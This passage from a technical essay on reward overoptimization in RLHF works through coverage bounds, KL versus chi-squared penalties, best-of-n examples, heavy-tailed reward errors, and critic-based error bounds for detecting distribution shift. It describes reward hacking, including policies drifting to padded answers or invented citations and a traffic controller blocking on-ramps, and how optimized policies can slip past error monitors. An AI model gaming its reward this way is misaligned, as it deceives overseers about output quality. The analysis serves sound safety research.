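The ratio $w$ is a product of a prompt ratio and a response ratio, which gives

$$C^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]\right].$$

Tang and colleagues replace the inner average with its largest value over all prompts and obtain $C \le C_{\text{prompt}}\,C_{\text{pol}}$. Suppose medical questions made up 5% of the labeled prompts and now make up 50% of prompts. Then $C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{0.5^2/0.05+0.5^2/0.95} \approx 2.3$, even if the policy has not changed. If the policy factor is 2.9, the bound on $C$ is about 6.6.

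The split helps with diagnosis because new prompts and a drifted policy require different remedies. But $C_{\text{pol}}$ depends on the worst prompt, so a policy that has radically changed its answer to one prompt in ten thousand can have a very large $C_{\text{pol}}$ even when $C$ is modest.

Labeling some of the current policy's responses could help by limiting the policy factor. If these make up 10% of the labeled responses to each prompt, no response can be more than 10 times as likely under the policy as under the labeled distribution, so the policy factor is at most $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$, however far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The error term also changes, because it now includes the reward model's mistakes on the new responses.

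### Why KL divergence does not limit the coefficient

For the rest of this discussion, let the prompts stay the same and let the reference policy be the source of the labeled responses. Both measures then average the same ratio over the policy's outputs:

$$C^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[w], \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log w].$$

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so $C \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A large KL divergence therefore implies a large coefficient. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a root mean square error of 0.1, the coverage bound exceeds 1 for any policy whose KL divergence is above 4.6 nats. The bound is uninformative for these policies because the gap can't be larger than 1.

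A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small $C$. Suppose the policy behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular 100-token reply, to which the reference policy assigned a probability of $e^{-100}$. The KL divergence is only 0.94 nats, but $C$ is about $5\times 10^{19}$. The coefficient is far too pessimistic here, since changing 1% of the outputs can't move the average error by more than 0.02 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. KL divergence does limit changes in the average of a bounded quantity. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to show that a gain in average reward is at most the maximum reward times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The same inequality limits changes in the reward model's average error. However, the limit doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy, so it is the same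 for a nearly perfect reward model and a useless one, and for a quantity with a range of 1 it stops being informative at 2 nats.

A KL penalty grows in proportion to a response's log ratio, while a chi-squared penalty grows exponentially with it (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, *Correlated Proxies*). A response with a log ratio of 10 adds about 10 to the average under KL and about 22,000 under chi-squared. This changes how far the best policy can move under each penalty (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty strength is 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about $e^{20}$, or 485 million, times as likely as before. Adding a chi-squared term lowers that limit to roughly 21 times, up to a constant factor.

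Huang and colleagues prefer chi-squared because, as in the coverage bound, it measures how well a reward model's accuracy transfers from the reference policy to another one. Their version compares score differences between a response from the policy and one from the reference policy, so it doesn't matter that Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. They also bound the labeled error in terms of the number of comparisons, assuming that the class of reward models contains the true reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, 1,000 candidate reward models and 95% confidence, their guarantee of a root mean square error of 0.1 requires about 7 million comparisons, partly because of a factor of $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. When one response is much better than the other, annotators nearly always choose it, so their choices show little about how much better it is.

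The experimental evidence for chi-squared is only suggestive. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold standard. The reference policy had a gold reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference of 0.13 between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs with different random seeds, which was 0.27.

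Huang and colleagues found a clearer contrast when they trained a summarization model by direct preference optimization, with and without a chi-squared term. They measured how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to those in the dataset. At a standard penalty strength and one pass over the data, the chi-squared method won 56.5% of comparisons and direct preference optimization won 55.8%. With a penalty ten times weaker and four passes, these figures fell to 51.6% and 0.5%. They tuned extra parameters for the chi-squared method, which may account for some of the difference but hardly most of it.

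### Best-of-n, worked exactly

Best-of-n sampling allows an exact comparison of all these measures. Rank each response by the share $u$ of the reference policy's responses that score below it. With continuous scores, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The best of $n$ responses has rank at most $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. Its density is therefore $n u^{n-1}$, and this is also the ratio $w$. Integrating gives

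$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad C = \frac{n}{\sqrt{2n-1}}.$$

The ratio exceeds 1 above the rank $u^* = n^{-1/(n-1)}$, so total variation is $u^* - (u^*)^n = u^*(1-1/n)$. The best possible discriminator, given equal numbers of responses from each distribution, is right with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. The bound in the last column is for rewards between 0 and 1 and a root mean square error of 0.1 on the labeled distribution.

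| n | KL (nats) | Best discriminator accuracy | Coverage coefficient | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 62.5% | 1.15 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 89% | 2.87 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 4.30 | 98.4% | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 99.6% | 22.4 | 2.24 |

Between n = 200 and n = 1000, the discriminator's accuracy rises by barely one percentage point, while KL divergence rises by 1.6 nats and the coverage coefficient more than doubles. A developer who tracks only this accuracy, or the proxy A-distance computed from it, would hardly notice that selection had become five times as strong. The coverage bound becomes uninformative at around n = 200.

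How close the gap comes to the bound depends on where the errors are. Suppose the 1% of responses with the highest scores have a proxy reward near 1 but a gold reward of 0, and all other scores are accurate. The root mean square error is about 0.1. Best-of-200 then picks one of these bad responses 87% of the time, for a gap of about 0.87. If every score is instead wrong by 0.1, up or down, the root mean square error is about the same, but the gap can't exceed 0.1. All the distances in the table are the same in both cases.

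*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. It is close to exact when the $n$ samples are unlikely to contain the same response twice, as with long free-form answers. For a model that answers yes or no with equal probability, the true KL divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, although the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1000. The coverage coefficient in that case is at most 1.41 instead of 22.4. Plotting failures against the formula would therefore overstate the distance when answers are short.

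### Equal KL divergence, different gaps

KL divergence can bound the gap using the reward model's error if the error has light tails, meaning that large errors are exponentially rare. Tang and colleagues use a change-of-measure inequality elsewhere in their paper that gives, for any $s > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\Delta] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL} + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{labeled}}\big[e^{s\Delta}\big]}{s}.$$

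If $\Delta$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the right-hand side equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ at the best choice of $s$. This can be far smaller than the coverage bound. But the exponential inside the average gives enormous weight to rare large errors, and that average can be infinite when the errors are heavy-tailed.

An example with normal distributions shows how much change even this bound allows. On the reference policy's outputs, gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, and proxy reward equals gold reward plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The policy shifts the means of gold reward and error without changing their spread. The KL divergence is then half the squared distance between the old and new means, with each quantity measured in its own standard deviations, so 8 nats allow a shift of 4 standard deviations in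 any direction.

| Direction of the shift | Gain in gold reward | Gain in proxy reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 3.58 | 4.47 | 0.89 |
| Error | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In every row, the KL divergence is 8 nats and the best discriminator is right 97.7% of the time. The coverage coefficient is $e^8$, about 2,980, which makes the coverage bound on the gap almost 1,500. The light-tailed bound is $0.5\times\sqrt{16} = 2.0$, which equals the gap of a policy that only accumulates error. The shift is the same size in every row, so no measure of distance between the two distributions can distinguish the rows. A developer would also need to know the shift's direction relative to the reward model's error, and unlabeled text doesn't contain that information.

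Training against the proxy reward produces the middle row, because that row has the largest gain in proxy reward for 8 nats. More pressure widens the gap between proxy and gold reward, but gold reward always rises by 80% of the gain in proxy reward. So gold reward never peaks here, and a developer who stopped training because of the gap would lose improvements that people would have liked.

### A guarantee about gold reward

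Laidlaw and colleagues also bound gold reward directly. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and gold reward on the reference policy's outputs, and express the changes $g$ in gold reward and $\hat g$ in proxy reward in standard deviations under that policy. The part of the proxy reward that gold reward does not explain has variance $1-r^2$, and the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument limits its growth to $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. This gives

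$$g \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\hat g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is better than the one it started from. The developer can measure $\hat g$, estimate $\chi^2$, and get $r$ from gold scores for the reference policy's outputs alone, so this inequality is about as close as the theory comes to a usable forecast.

However, the bound stops guaranteeing an improvement very early. In the normal example, where the correlation is 0.89, best-of-8 sampling has a guaranteed gold gain of 0.69 standard deviations and a true gain of 1.27. At n = 64 the guarantee has dropped to −0.17, so the bound no longer excludes a loss, while the true gain has risen to 2.10 and is still growing. Stopping when the guarantee disappears would be safe but would miss much of the available improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy could improve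 on both rewards, but no policy has a positive guarantee.

### What makes gold reward peak

The medical run of Yang and colleagues peaked, so real training must contain something that the normal example leaves out, perhaps a heavy-tailed error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

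The construction moves a small amount of probability far into the tail. Suppose the probability of a proxy reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for $t$ above 1. A policy that raises the probability of exceeding 10,000 to one in a thousand gains about 15 in average proxy reward and has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. A policy that instead raises the probability of exceeding a million to one in 100,000 has the same gain, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The coverage coefficient rises from about 1,000 for the first policy to about 10,000 for the second. A discriminator would do barely better than chance in either case.

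If that tail consists of error, the gap is huge but gold reward has hardly changed, because nearly all the outputs are the same as before. The theorem therefore describes a policy that fails to improve, not one that gets worse. Kwa and colleagues add that the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and that training is more likely to produce both a large KL divergence and a large reward.

Their results on selection come closer to showing a peak in gold reward. If a policy draws only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and the error is independent of gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then average gold reward returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. A simple example, with rare large errors standing in for a heavy tail, shows how average gold reward changes along the way. Gold reward is again normal with standard deviation 1. The reward model is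 exactly right on 99.9% of responses and adds 10 points to the other 0.1%, which are chosen at random.

| Threshold | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap | Coverage bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.69 | 2.27 | 0.42 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 6.05 | 6.14 | 1.89 | 4.26 | 6.53 |
| 4 | 6.88 | 9.82 | 0.13 | 9.69 | 9.85 |

Gold reward rises, peaks and collapses within about 3 nats. It collapses when responses good enough to pass the threshold become rarer than the reward model's large mistakes. The root mean square error on labeled data is 0.32, lower than the 0.5 in the normal example, where gold reward never fell. Because these errors stop at 10 points, gold reward would recover at much higher thresholds, but a true heavy tail has no largest error. Forecasting the peak would require knowing the frequency of mistakes as rare as one in a thousand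 responses, and average error is a poor guide to that.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are independent and light-tailed, gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that gold reward itself has no upper limit. They then tested which case applies to actual reward models. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. Its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the sequences they found were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise reward by less than 0.03 points.

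This is decent evidence against catastrophic tails in that model, but 16,000 samples can't show much about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and optimization pushes the policy toward exactly those. The test also measured the distribution of scores, while the theorems concern the distribution of errors. Scores with a fixed range, such as a judge's mark from 0 to 100, cannot be heavy-tailed, but they can still produce the pattern in the table if a few bad responses get the top mark.

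Gold reward can also fall because the relation between proxy and gold reward changes away from the labeled data. This can happen without unusual tails if the error depends on what the policy writes, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption probably fails in practice. It happens in the example with padded answers. Once plain answers have nearly disappeared, raising proxy reward further means replacing good answers with padded ones.

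Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this kind of breakdown. They studied a traffic simulator that rewards a controller for average vehicle speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The optimized controller blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved fast but the cars on the ramps never arrived. In all five of their settings, including RLHF, they found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated under the initial policy, and that optimizing the proxy lowered the true reward below its starting level.

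### Low error on labeled data, high regret

Regret is the gold reward of the best available policy minus that of the trained policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently low error on the labeled distribution guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error there are labeled distributions under which regret can be high. It also shows that similar problems persist when training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

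The coverage bound makes both halves of the result plausible. If every response has a labeled probability of at least $m$, then $C$ is at most $1/\sqrt{m}$, and an error well below $\sqrt{m}$ keeps the gap small for every policy. This requirement is reasonable for a choice among ten responses, but no reward model will meet it for long texts, where $m$ may be $e^{-100}$ or less. If the error is fixed, even at 0.01, one response in 10,000 can be worthless but have a perfect score, and an unrestrained policy will write only such responses.

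Huang and colleagues give an example in which a penalty does not reliably help. It has one prompt with four possible responses. The reference policy gives response A half of the time, B and C 0.05% of the time each, and D the rest of the time. The gold reward is 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. A second reward model matches the gold reward except that it swaps the scores of B and C. In 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither B nor C appears. Both reward models then fit the data equally well, and training may return the wrong one. The wrong model's root mean square error on the labeled distribution is only 0.03.

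With a KL penalty of strength 0.072, the policy trained on the wrong reward model gives A half the time and C the other half. Its KL divergence is 3.4 nats, its proxy reward is 0.75 and its gold reward is 0.25, no better than at the start. Halving the penalty moves 99.9% of the probability to C, and gold reward drops to almost zero. Doubling it to 0.145 keeps 94% on A and raises gold reward to 0.47. So a KL penalty can work here, but the right strength depends on how rare the overrated response is, and the data contain no example of it. With the combined chi-squared and KL penalty, a strength of only 0.032 keeps 99% of the probability on A.

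Huang and colleagues use a version with two prompts to show that a stronger KL penalty does not solve the problem. On the added prompt, the best response is only slightly better than the others, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the failure on the original prompt also stops the policy from learning that small difference. For any strength of the KL penalty, the loss relative to always giving A is therefore at least of order $1/\log n$ for $n$ comparisons, with some constant probability. With the chi-squared term, the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

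## Theory: bounds from a critic trained to disagree

A reward model that swaps the scores of two rare responses can fit the labeled comparisons as well as the correct model does. Developers can search for such alternatives by training a second model, called the critic, to agree with the reward model on labeled comparisons and disagree with it as often as possible on the policy's outputs. If the critic rarely disagrees on those outputs, the reward model is probably still accurate there, unless human judgment follows a rule that the critic cannot represent. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) turns this idea into an error bound and tests it on image classifiers.

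### The bound and its proof

Let $h$ be the model under test, $c$ the critic and $f$ the true labels. The disagreement discrepancy is how much more often the critic disagrees with $h$ on new data than on labeled data:

$$\Gamma(h,c) = \varepsilon_\pi(h,c) - \varepsilon_L(h,c).$$

A critic that disagrees with $h$ on 4% of labeled pairs and 14% of the policy's pairs has a discrepancy of 0.10. With the true labels in place of the critic, the disagreement rates are error rates, so by definition

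$$\varepsilon_\pi(h) = \varepsilon_L(h) + \Gamma(h,f).$$

Nobody can compute $\Gamma(h,f)$ without new labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the critic they find has at least as large a discrepancy as the true labels, $\Gamma(h,f)\le\Gamma(h,c)$. Under this assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_\pi(h) \le \hat\varepsilon_L(h) + \hat\Gamma(h,c) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_L+4n_\pi)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_L\,n_\pi}},$$

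where the hats mark averages over $n_L$ labeled and $n_\pi$ unlabeled inputs that played no part in training either model.

Without the hats and the last term, the inequality follows from the identity and the assumption. Each labeled input adds between $-1/n_L$ and $1/n_L$ to the estimate, and each new input adds between 0 and $1/n_\pi$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms is likely to be from its expected value, then gives the square root.

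This sampling term is far smaller than the one in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. At 95% confidence, it falls to 0.05 with about 3,000 inputs from each distribution, whereas the older bound needed about 420 million for the review classifiers. The older bound needs more because it must hold for every model in the class at once, while this one covers a single model and a critic chosen before anyone looks at the held-out data.

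The assumption replaces λ, and it can fail for the same reason. In the earlier example where the class contains only a "longer" and a "shorter" reward model, no critic disagrees with the "longer" model more often on the policy's pairs than on the labeled ones. The discrepancy and the bound before the sampling term are therefore both 0, but the true error is 100%. Adding the model that prefers answers close to 300 words raises the discrepancy to 1 and makes the bound correct.

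Rosenfeld and Garg defend the assumption on the grounds that the true labels are fixed, not chosen to make $h$ look bad. A sufficiently expressive class should therefore contain some critic that makes $h$ look worse than the true labels do. They also cite evidence that linear classifiers on a network's internal features can stay accurate under large shifts, so a linear critic can probably come close to matching the true labels.

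### Circles and squares

In their example, a classifier separates circles from squares with a straight line. The labeled shapes lie in one region of the plane and the new shapes in another. A straight line can also separate these two regions, so the H-divergence and its symmetric-difference version are both at their maximum, and bounds built on them are useless for every classifier.

A critic must classify the labeled shapes the same way as the classifier being tested. If that classifier is the line with the widest margin between circles and squares, a straight-line critic can disagree with it on only about half of the new shapes. The discrepancy is then about 0.5, which guarantees about 50% accuracy on those shapes. The classifier could be wrong on all of them only if the true boundary were more complicated than a straight line. If training had produced a different line, a straight-line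 critic could agree with it on every labeled shape and disagree on every new one. The discrepancy would be 1, and the bound would correctly offer no guarantee, because a simple rule could make the classifier wrong on every new shape.

Chance accuracy with two classes is 50%, so even the favorable case is a modest success. Fixing the tested model can tighten the bound and never loosens it, because the discrepancy is at most half the symmetric-difference divergence. In the example with plain, good and padded answers, fixing the model doesn't help at t = 16. The worst critic ranks good answers first and padded answers last, and its discrepancy is 0.74, exactly half the divergence. Both quantities are the same whether or not people like padded answers.

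### How often the bound held on images

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets. The new images, for example, came from other hospitals or later years, or were drawings instead of photographs. Their critics were linear and used either the classifier's internal features or only its final class scores. They set $\delta$ to 0.01 and compared the results with four methods that estimate accuracy from the classifier's confidence. One of these, average thresholded confidence, chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of labeled inputs above it equals the classifier's accuracy on labeled data. The share of new inputs above the same threshold is then the estimate of accuracy on the new data.

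| Method | Average distance from true accuracy (points) | Did not overstate accuracy | Average overstatement in the other cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Critic on class scores | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Critic on class scores, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.5 |
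| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16.7% | 12.2 |
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 11.8 |

The confidence methods came closer on average, but they usually overestimated accuracy, and by more as the true error grew, which makes them poorly suited to warning of failure. The critic bound stayed valid and informative for accuracy drops as large as 70%.

Some of this advantage comes from making conservative estimates, which other methods can also do. Rosenfeld and Garg lowered the rival estimates by a constant learned from the other datasets. With a target of 95% valid estimates, average thresholded confidence gave valid estimates 94.4% of the time and matched the critic bound's average distance of 15 points. When its estimates were invalid, though, they overstated accuracy by almost 9 points.

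They also predicted that the bound would fail for classifiers trained with methods that alter a network's features until a discriminator cannot tell labeled inputs from new ones. A critic with discrepancy $\Gamma$ can serve as a discriminator with accuracy $(1+\Gamma)/2$ by guessing "new" wherever it disagrees with the classifier. Features that keep a discriminator's accuracy low therefore also keep a critic's discrepancy low. For classifiers trained this way, the bound on class scores held in only 75% of cases.

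Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, reran these tests and again found that the bound on class scores held 98.9% of the time. They noticed that where labeled and new data overlap, the training objective rewards the critic for both agreeing and disagreeing on similar inputs. Their version gives less weight to new inputs that a discriminator misclassifies as labeled. This reduced the average distance from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the bound then held only 93.4% of the time, short of the 99% that the theorem guarantees when its assumptions hold. They also added a dataset of online comments and list performance estimates for large language models as future work.

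### Losses that miss the largest disagreement

A count of disagreements has no useful gradient, so researchers train critics on a smooth loss instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, the earlier losses can miss the largest disagreement even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. A critic that finds too little disagreement makes the bound too low.

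The ideal critic disagrees wherever new data is denser than labeled data. With ten classes, the best critic under Rosenfeld and Garg's loss keeps agreeing until new data is 1.8 times as dense. Their loss compares the score of the tested model's answer with the average score of the other nine classes, but the critic disagrees if even one of the nine scores higher. Marchant and colleagues use $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the critic gives to the tested model's answer. This loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, and they prove that minimizing it maximizes the discrepancy in the limit. It produced the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model.

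The paper shows that the old and new losses are equivalent when there are only two classes, as in a preference between two responses. The flaw in the old loss would therefore not affect a critic for a reward model, and the new loss would not improve the critic.

### A test for harmful shift

A classifier two-sample test flags any detectable difference, including a spelling change that affects no reward model's scores. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) defines a shift as harmful if several models that all perform well on the labeled distribution disagree more often on the new one.

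Their test trains a critic to fit the labeled data and to disagree with the deployed model on a small set of new inputs. The weight on disagreement is $1/(m+1)$ for $m$ new inputs, so disagreeing on all of them counts less than getting one more labeled input right. The test then trains up to four more critics to disagree on the inputs where no earlier critic did. To measure normal disagreement, they repeat the procedure 100 times on held-out sets from the labeled distribution. The test reports harmful shift if the new set produces more disagreement than 95% of those runs.

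The deployed model's accuracy drops from 93% to 81% on tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital. With 10 of those images, this test detected the shift 97% of the time, while a classifier two-sample test detected it 11% of the time. With 50 images from a re-collected version of a standard photo dataset, the rates were 83% and 4%. On medical records, the two-sample test needed about 40 samples to match this test. The two-sample test is at a disadvantage here because it must train on half of the new inputs and test on the other half.

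RLHF developers can easily generate thousands of outputs from a policy, so they have little need for a test that works on small samples. A test that does not flag harmless shifts would be more useful, but these results provide little evidence on whether this one does, because all three shifts lowered performance. A statistically significant result also does not give an error rate. With thousands of outputs, even a trivial rise in disagreement would probably be significant, so a developer would learn more from the size of the discrepancy.

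### A second reward head as critic

None of these papers applies the bound to a reward model, and no published study seems to have done so. The following procedure extrapolates from the image experiments.

A reward model computes a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ and multiplies it by a weight vector $w$, its head, to get a score. For a pair of responses, let $d=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$. The reward model prefers the first response when $w\cdot d$ is positive. The critic keeps the same features but has a second head $v$. If $s$ is $+1$ when the reward model prefers the first response and $-1$ otherwise, the developer trains $v$ to minimize

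$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{labeled}}\big[-\log\sigma(s\,v\cdot d)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[-\log\sigma(-s\,v\cdot d)\big].$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward model's predicted preferences as labels, and with those labels reversed on the policy's pairs. The developer then measures both disagreement rates on held-out pairs and adds the difference between them to the reward model's error on held-out human comparisons. The calculation takes little compute because only one vector needs training, and the policy's pairs need no annotation.

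Suppose the reward model misorders 30% of labeled pairs and the discrepancy is 0.10. With 5,000 held-out pairs of each kind and 99% confidence, the sampling term is 0.05 and the bound is 0.45. A discrepancy above 0.15 would raise the bound above 0.50, the error rate of random guessing. For an image classifier with a labeled error of 5%, the discrepancy could be much larger before the bound reached 0.50.

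The tighter variant from the image tests also can't be used with reward models. A reward model gives each response only one score, so a linear critic that uses only scores must agree with the model on every pair or on none, and its discrepancy is always 0. The critic therefore has to use features, and on images that version was 28 points too pessimistic on average.

The bound can also give information about gold reward if each new pair combines a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The share of pairs in which people prefer the policy's response is at least the share in which the reward model scores it higher, minus the reward model's error. If the reward model scores the policy's response higher 90% of the time and the bound on its error is 0.45, people prefer that response at least 45% of the time, which doesn't show that the policy improved on the reference.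 Even with a discrepancy of 0, the guarantee would be only 55%.

Annotator noise can loosen the bound or make it fail. Suppose annotators split 75 to 25 on every pair, and the reward model contradicts the majority on 5% of labeled pairs and 15% of the policy's pairs. Its error rises from 0.275 to 0.325. A critic that matches the majority has a discrepancy of 0.10, which gives a bound of 0.375, so the bound holds but is looser than it would be without noise. But an optimized policy may write two responses of nearly equal quality, and annotators may then split 60 to 40. If the reward model still contradicts the majority on 5% of these pairs, its error is 0.41. The same critic now has a discrepancy of 0, which gives a bound of 0.275, below the actual error. Training might find a critic with a larger discrepancy, but nothing guarantees it.

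### When the policy chooses the test data

The argument for the assumption was that neither the true labels nor the new data were chosen to make the tested model fail. In a footnote, Rosenfeld and Garg remark that a truly worst-case labeling would produce 0% accuracy, and ask when that ever happens. Accuracy could come close to 0% when a policy is optimized against the reward model. In the example with padded answers, the reward model ranks 17% of pairs correctly at t = 32, because the policy has moved to responses that the reward model overrates.

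The bound still holds under selection if some head on the reward model's features reproduces human judgment, because the best critic then has at least as large a discrepancy as that head, whatever the policy writes. The bound can fail when selection is combined with features that miss something human judgment depends on. In the earlier example of invented citations, suppose the citations are fake in 2% of labeled pairs and 60% of the policy's. A reward model that always prefers the answer with citations then has those same error rates. If the features record only whether an answer has citations, every pair gives the critic the same input, so the discrepancy is 0. With a sampling term of 0.05, the bound is 7%, although the error on the policy's pairs is 60%.

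A critic that retrains the whole network might learn to recognize invented citations, but it might also learn to disagree on nearly every policy output, which would make the bound useless. Rosenfeld and Garg saw a mild form of this trade-off. As they gave critics fewer dimensions of the features, the bounds tightened and eventually became invalid. Without labels on the policy's outputs, there is no sure way to find the right size for the critic.

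Marchant and colleagues offer the closest experimental evidence. They altered images by at most 4/255 per pixel value to push the true error above the bound. When they altered half the images, the bound from Rosenfeld and Garg's loss fell below the true error in at least nine of 17 pairs of labeled and new datasets, compared with none before the attack. For the new loss, the count rose from one to at least four. On one object-recognition dataset, the true error rose from 46.5% to 69.7% while the bound from the older loss fell from 48.4% to 44.9%. The overall trend is clear, but they ran each attack only once and caution against reading much into single pairs.

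An RLHF policy is less adversarial than this attack because it is trained only to get a high score, not to keep the critic's disagreement low. But it is also more dangerous in that it can write anything, while the attack only makes tiny changes to existing inputs. It is therefore unclear how often the bound would fail for a policy, and the 98.9% from natural image shifts is probably too optimistic.

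Stronger guarantees exist for a learner that may abstain. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets an adversary who knows the trained classifier choose any test inputs. The algorithm then trains critics to agree with the classifier on the labeled data and disagree with it on the test inputs, and abstains wherever a critic disagrees. If the true labeling rule belongs to a class of VC dimension $d$, the error rate on test inputs plus the abstention rate on fresh inputs from the labeled distribution is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The learner must be able to abstain because an adversary who finds one misclassified input can keep submitting it, much as an optimized policy repeats a response that the reward model overrates.

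For a reward model, refusing could mean withholding the reward or sending the output to annotators. The guarantee caps refusals on the policy's outputs only at the refusal rate on labeled data plus total variation. For best-of-16 sampling, that cap permits refusing at least 78% of outputs. The condition on the labeling rule is also demanding. If the best rule in the class errs on a share $\eta$ of both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate below order $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is about 10% for $\eta$ = 1%, ignoring constants.

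Two methods use alternative reward heads to change training, not to forecast failure. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) trains the policy against the most pessimistic head within a confidence region around the learned one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces each response's advantage, roughly how much better it scored than expected, with the lowest value from any head within a fixed distance. Both methods discourage the policy from producing outputs on which the heads disagree. Low disagreement after such training would be weaker evidence of accuracy, because the remaining mistakes would tend to be ones that don't show up as disagreement between nearby heads.

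Researchers could test the assumption in experiments where a larger model supplies the gold reward. At each checkpoint, they would train a fresh critic, label the policy's pairs with the gold model, and check whether the critic's discrepancy still exceeds the reward model's actual rise in error. Rosenfeld and Garg did a similar check on images after the fact. For critics trained on features, they confirmed the assumption with near certainty in 55.7% of the shifts that had at least 500 test images, and the rest were inconclusive.

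## Static tests: does measured distance predict lost accuracy?

Ben-David and colleagues found with product reviews that a bound can rank cases correctly even when it is too loose to give a useful error rate. Only experiments can settle whether measured distances also rank cases correctly for reward models. The simplest are static tests, in which researchers score a finished reward model on several fixed datasets and check whether it loses more accuracy on those further from its training data. These tests take little compute because they don't require optimizing a policy.

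### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples could have come from the same distribution. The idea of using classification error to measure how far apart two distributions are goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, according to *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023). Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, worked out the properties of a modern version that can use neural networks. Applied to a policy, their test trains the same kind of discriminator as the proxy A-distance and could run as follows:

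1. Take prompts from the labeled data and have the current policy answer them. With the same prompts on both sides, a change of topic can't explain the result.
2. For each prompt, mark one labeled response 0 and one policy response 1.
3. Choose what the classifier sees, such as the full text, the features of a general language model, or the reward model's final layer.
4. Split the prompts at random into two groups and train the classifier on the responses to one group.
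5. Measure its accuracy on the responses to the other group, and calculate how often pure guessing would do as well.

If the two distributions are the same, the classifier can only guess. With $n$ held-out responses and an accuracy of $a$, the p-value is then approximately

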